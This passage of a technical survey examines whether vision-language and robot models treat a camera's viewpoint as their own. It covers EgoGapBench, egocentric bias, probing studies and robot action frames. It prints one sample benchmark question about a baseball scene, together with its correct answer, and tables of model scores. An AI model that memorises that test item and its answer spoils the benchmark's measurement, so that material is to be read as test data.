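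None of this footage shows the model's own surroundings. A person can follow every step of a cook's head-camera video without trying to pick up the knife. A model might likewise learn a lot about what people see and do without treating the camera's position as the one it has to act from.

### Choosing an action from where the camera is

In July 2026, Jung, Lee and colleagues introduced *EgoGapBench*, which tries to measure directly whether models take the camera's viewpoint as their own. They suspected that models could pass earlier first-person tests by looking for the camera wearer's hands. When the researchers flipped images from one such test upside down, a model gave nearly the same answers about what the wearer was doing, although no wearer could have had that view.

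They therefore wrote 1,000 questions about 440 ordinary photographs in which no part of a wearer's body is visible. Each photograph shows at least two people doing things that only one person can do at a time, such as batting in a baseball game. A model that picks one of these actions is clearly wrong, because someone else is already doing it. In the prompt, they tell the model that it is physically present and seeing the scene with its own eyes, and ask it to choose an action it could take right now without moving somewhere else.

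In one question, the photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate. The model has four options:

- watch the batter from deep in the outfield
- crouch behind the plate with a glove, ready to catch the ball
- hold the bat ready over the plate
- lean forward behind the plate to judge the pitch

The catcher and the batter, the second and third options, are both in the picture, so the viewer can't be either of them. The first option would require standing at the other end of the field. The remaining option, the umpire, fits the camera's position. Qwen3.5, an open model, chose the batter.

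The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The right answer to an "active" question is to do something, while the right answer to a "passive" one is something such as watching or listening.

| | All questions | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.5 | 93.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium setting) | 66.1 | 50.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.2 | 27.8 | 60.3 |
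| Qwen3.5 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.6 | 21.8 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 12.9 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 24.1 | 20.5 | 30.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | 16.1 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Random choice | 30.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 |

The human score comes from one person who answered 200 of the questions. The table includes the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 but not newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

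Most of the mistakes were answers that copied a visible person. In 382 of the questions, two options copy a visible person and a third fits the activity but not the camera's position. Qwen3.5 chose one of the two copying options in 69% of these questions, compared with 50% for random choice. GPT-5.4 chose one in 21.5% and the third option in 12.8%.

A separate trial confirmed that models tend to choose answers that describe visible actions. The researchers replaced the last option, "none of the above", with another action in 543 questions from an existing first-person test. When that action came from an unrelated video, Gemini 3 Flash chose it 10% of the time. When another person in the same scene was performing the action, the model chose it 52% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 67% with the original options to 32%.

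### What the scores measure

The researchers also tried adding an instruction not to choose an action that another person in the scene is performing. Gemma 4's score rose from 51.7% to 70.6%, and Qwen3.5's from 29.0% to 57.1%.

The other 618 questions have only three options, and both wrong ones copy a visible person, so the added instruction is enough to determine the answer however the model interprets the camera's position. Gemma 4 still got only 77% of these right. Some of its errors must therefore have other causes, such as failing to match the written options to the people in the picture or failing to follow the instruction. The benchmark's overall score depends on these more ordinary abilities as well as on using a viewpoint.

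The same loophole affects the results of training. After training on separate questions of the same type, Qwen3.5 scored 75.2%. On the four-option questions, it avoided copying in 85% of cases, up from 31% before training. When it avoided copying, it chose the right position 73% of the time, down from 79%. The cases where it avoided copying before training may have been easier, so the drop doesn't prove that the model got worse at locating itself. The training clearly taught it not to copy, but there is little sign that it taught the model where it was.

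Training on existing first-person data lowered the scores of all five open models, and their average fell from 29.9% to 18.2%. Their scores on a test of first-person scene understanding hardly changed, so the training had not simply made them worse overall. Jung and colleagues suggest that such data lets a model rely on visible hands and objects. It may also teach the model to name whatever action is visible, which is usually the wearer's own in head-camera video but is the wrong answer in EgoGapBench.

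### Taking somebody else's place

Other tests require a viewpoint different from the camera's, and on these, models tend to make the opposite mistake of answering from the camera's viewpoint. For instance, a card that reads "61" to the camera reads "19" to a person facing the camera across a table. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) tested 103 models on problems of this kind, where they had to identify how a string of characters would look from the opposite side. Most scored below chance, and about three-quarters of the errors reproduced the camera's view.

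The paper calls this egocentric bias. If the bias came from models taking the camera's viewpoint as their own, it should help them on EgoGapBench, where that viewpoint is the correct one, but they often choose what someone else is doing. The tests differ in many ways, but a simpler explanation fits both results. The camera's frame may be just the format of the image, and the model may describe the scene as it appears there. That description would use the camera's left and right, and the batter's action would be more prominent in it than anything an unseen umpire might do.

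In *S-Mind*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the arrangement of objects from the internal activity of open models while they answered questions about another viewpoint. When the researchers rotated the decoded arrangement to that viewpoint themselves, it gave the right relation between the objects for 95% of the questions. When they looked for an arrangement that the model had already rotated, they got the right relation for only 33% at the first mention of the objects and 47% at the last. The models had the layout from the camera's position but had mostly not converted it to the other viewpoint.

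Fu and colleagues then trained a model to produce a new internal description of the scene whenever its reasoning moved to a new viewpoint. Probes located points relative to the new viewpoint with 82% accuracy in this model, compared with at most 37% in the other models probed. Across four spatial benchmarks, the trained model averaged 74.0% and GPT-6 Astra 73.6%. A model can therefore learn the conversion. The probes did not cover GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether it performs the conversion internally or reaches its answers another way.

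*LeRF* (September 2026) trains a model to choose a set of axes for the person or object whose viewpoint matters. A program draws these axes on the image, and the model reasons from the marked image. This improved its results on several perspective-taking tests.

*Contextual Observer Grounding* (Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk, September 2026) gives a model pictures of a house and a speaker's statement, such as "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed." The book isn't in the pictures, and the model has to mark where it would be. It must first work out that the speaker was standing by a lamp. Naming the lamp only reduced GPT-5.4's average error from 0.315 to 0.311 of the picture's width. Showing it the room from the speaker's position reduced the error to 0.189, so some of the difficulty lies in placing an unseen object, even from a known viewpoint.

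Scores from the past few months vary widely between tasks:

- *SpatialSkill* (2026) reported 51.9% for the best model it tested on perspective-taking in City-Cube, a test of reasoning across several views, compared with 87.4% for humans. The best model overall was a mid-sized open one, so this isn't a measure of the strongest systems.
- In October, *Same Space or Not* (2026) showed models four images and asked them to find contradictions between the views. On the geometric questions, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7% and humans 83.3%.
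- In November, Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialToM*, tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on what another agent in a simulated home can see and knows. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1% when the researchers supplied a correct record of the physical events.

The last test is a much richer version of the chimpanzee-style food task. In one example, the observer has seen four books and its partner only two, so the partner's request for "the book on the table" has to refer to one of those two. Models did much better when given a correct record, which suggests that many errors came from misperceiving the scene rather than misunderstanding the partner's position. Even then, they had trouble with uncertain beliefs and with choosing actions that complemented their partner's.

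### Learning to see and move together

Video alone doesn't show how the camera wearer's body moved, so EgoAgent (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns from both first-person video and the wearer's three-dimensional body poses. Its input alternates between images and movements. From the sequence so far, a single network learns to predict the wearer's next movement and an internal description of the next view. It also learns to give similar descriptions to different crops of the same image, which helps it recognise what it sees.

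Joint training is meant to let these abilities support one another, because what the wearer sees helps to predict how they will move, which in turn helps to predict what they will see next. Given one picture from a basketball court and poses for dribbling, shooting and passing, EgoAgent predicted a different next view for each pose.

To measure the benefit, the researchers removed parts of the training from a smaller version of the model. With all three parts, it picked out the correct next view 37.8% of the time. This fell to 34.9% without movement prediction and to 33.2% when the model learned only to predict the next view. It was less clear whether learning to predict views improved movement prediction. A model that learned only to predict movement placed the joints slightly more accurately (an average error of 14.3 centimetres against 14.5), but predicted their speeds less well.

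Joint training therefore teaches a model how a body's movements relate to the view from that body, which training on video alone does not. But the body belongs to the person wearing the camera, and although EgoAgent predicts what that person will do, its predictions don't change the recording. A careful spectator with access to the same poses could learn the same connection.

Robot research also suggests that movement data matters more than additional footage. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports that adding first-person video alone only slightly improved a robot's handling of objects, while adding people's arm movements as training targets helped more. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that more data of this kind improved predictions of wrist movements more than predictions of finger movements.

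### The frame in which a robot acts

To use human recordings, designers have to choose a frame for the movements that both people and robots can use. Current models use several.

| Frame of the movement | Example | Does it move with the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's base | π0, a widely used model for robot arms | Yes, if the base moves |
| Wrist's own pose at the start of the movement | EgoScale, the research behind GR00T N1.7 | Yes, with the hand |
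| Head camera | IronMind, from the company XPENG | Yes, with the head |

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the wrist as the reference frame so that the wearer's head movements don't affect the target. If the hand moves 10 centimetres in the direction it is pointing, the description is the same whether or not the head turns. The model still has to infer the hand's direction from the camera image, so the camera's position still affects the input.

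*EWAM* (2026) argues for using the head camera's frame because human recordings and robots both provide it. *IronMind* (2026) tested this frame against one fixed to the torso. On six tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the camera version succeeded in 55.0% of trials and the torso version in 26.7%. Both frames are egocentric, so the test compares two parts of one body, as in the panned-camera example. Part of the difference may come from the training data. Head-camera recordings don't show how the wearer's torso was positioned, so designers who use a torso frame have to guess, for example by assuming an upright, rigid spine.

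Either choice requires knowing where the camera is. IronMind's movements must be converted from the head camera's frame to the arms' frame, which depends on measuring how the camera is mounted on the robot. If someone remounts the camera, a new measurement can correct the conversion without retraining the network.

A model that outputs movements in the base's frame has no such separate conversion to correct. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested GR00T N1.7 on a real arm, and it succeeded in 64.7% of trials with the camera at its usual angle. Moving the camera 5° around the robot reduced this to 52.0%, and moving it 10° reduced it to 35.7%. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites a simulated benchmark on which changes to the camera cut success from over 90% to below 30%.

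Training can reduce this weakness. In August 2026, Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained π0.5, a successor to π0, with a single fixed camera beside the robot. They hid the robot's wrist camera throughout so that its view could not compensate for changes in the fixed camera's position. The success rate was 91.1% with the fixed camera in its usual position and 16.8% after it was moved. They then trained the model on pairs of images that showed the same moment from two positions, and rewarded it for producing the same movement for both. The success rate with a moved camera rose to 87.2%. Most of that gain came from the variety of camera positions, since training on the same images without the extra reward gave 79.8%.

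The trained model has learned to do the same thing wherever the camera is. This is correct for a camera beside the robot, because the cup's position relative to the arm doesn't depend on where the camera is. The model would be wrong to treat that camera's position as its own. If the model has a functional perspective, it is centred on the arm, although all its visual information comes from the camera beside it.

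### What a perfect score would leave open

EgoGapBench shows that first-person input doesn't guarantee that a model will choose actions suited to the camera's position. The models may still have a functional perspective in some settings. For example, a model that can't tell an umpire's job from a batter's might still steer a robot correctly around a chair.

A perfect score would be equally hard to interpret. A baseball coach sitting in an office could look at the same photographs and say what a person standing at the camera should do. The coach would be working out someone else's options, and a model might do the same. Jung and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked what "I" should do next instead of what "you" could do, and Gemma 4 scored 49.4%, close to its original 51.7%. But both prompts told the model that it was present in the scene. A better comparison would ask about "the photographer"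 without mentioning the model. If the scores stayed the same, they would not depend on the model treating the camera's position as its own.

To amount to a point of view, the answer also has to guide action. When a chatbot picks the umpire's option, no body moves as a result, and its answer resembles a bearing on an operator's screen. If the same model plans for a robot standing behind the plate, its choice can control a body at the place it reasoned about.

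A tester could separate the two possibilities in a robot by secretly replacing its camera feed with that of a second robot nearby. When the first robot turned left, the image would not shift right as it should. A controller that compared its commands with the resulting images could detect this and stop steering by the borrowed view. A controller that kept steering by it would be using whatever view it received, without checking whether the view came from its own position.
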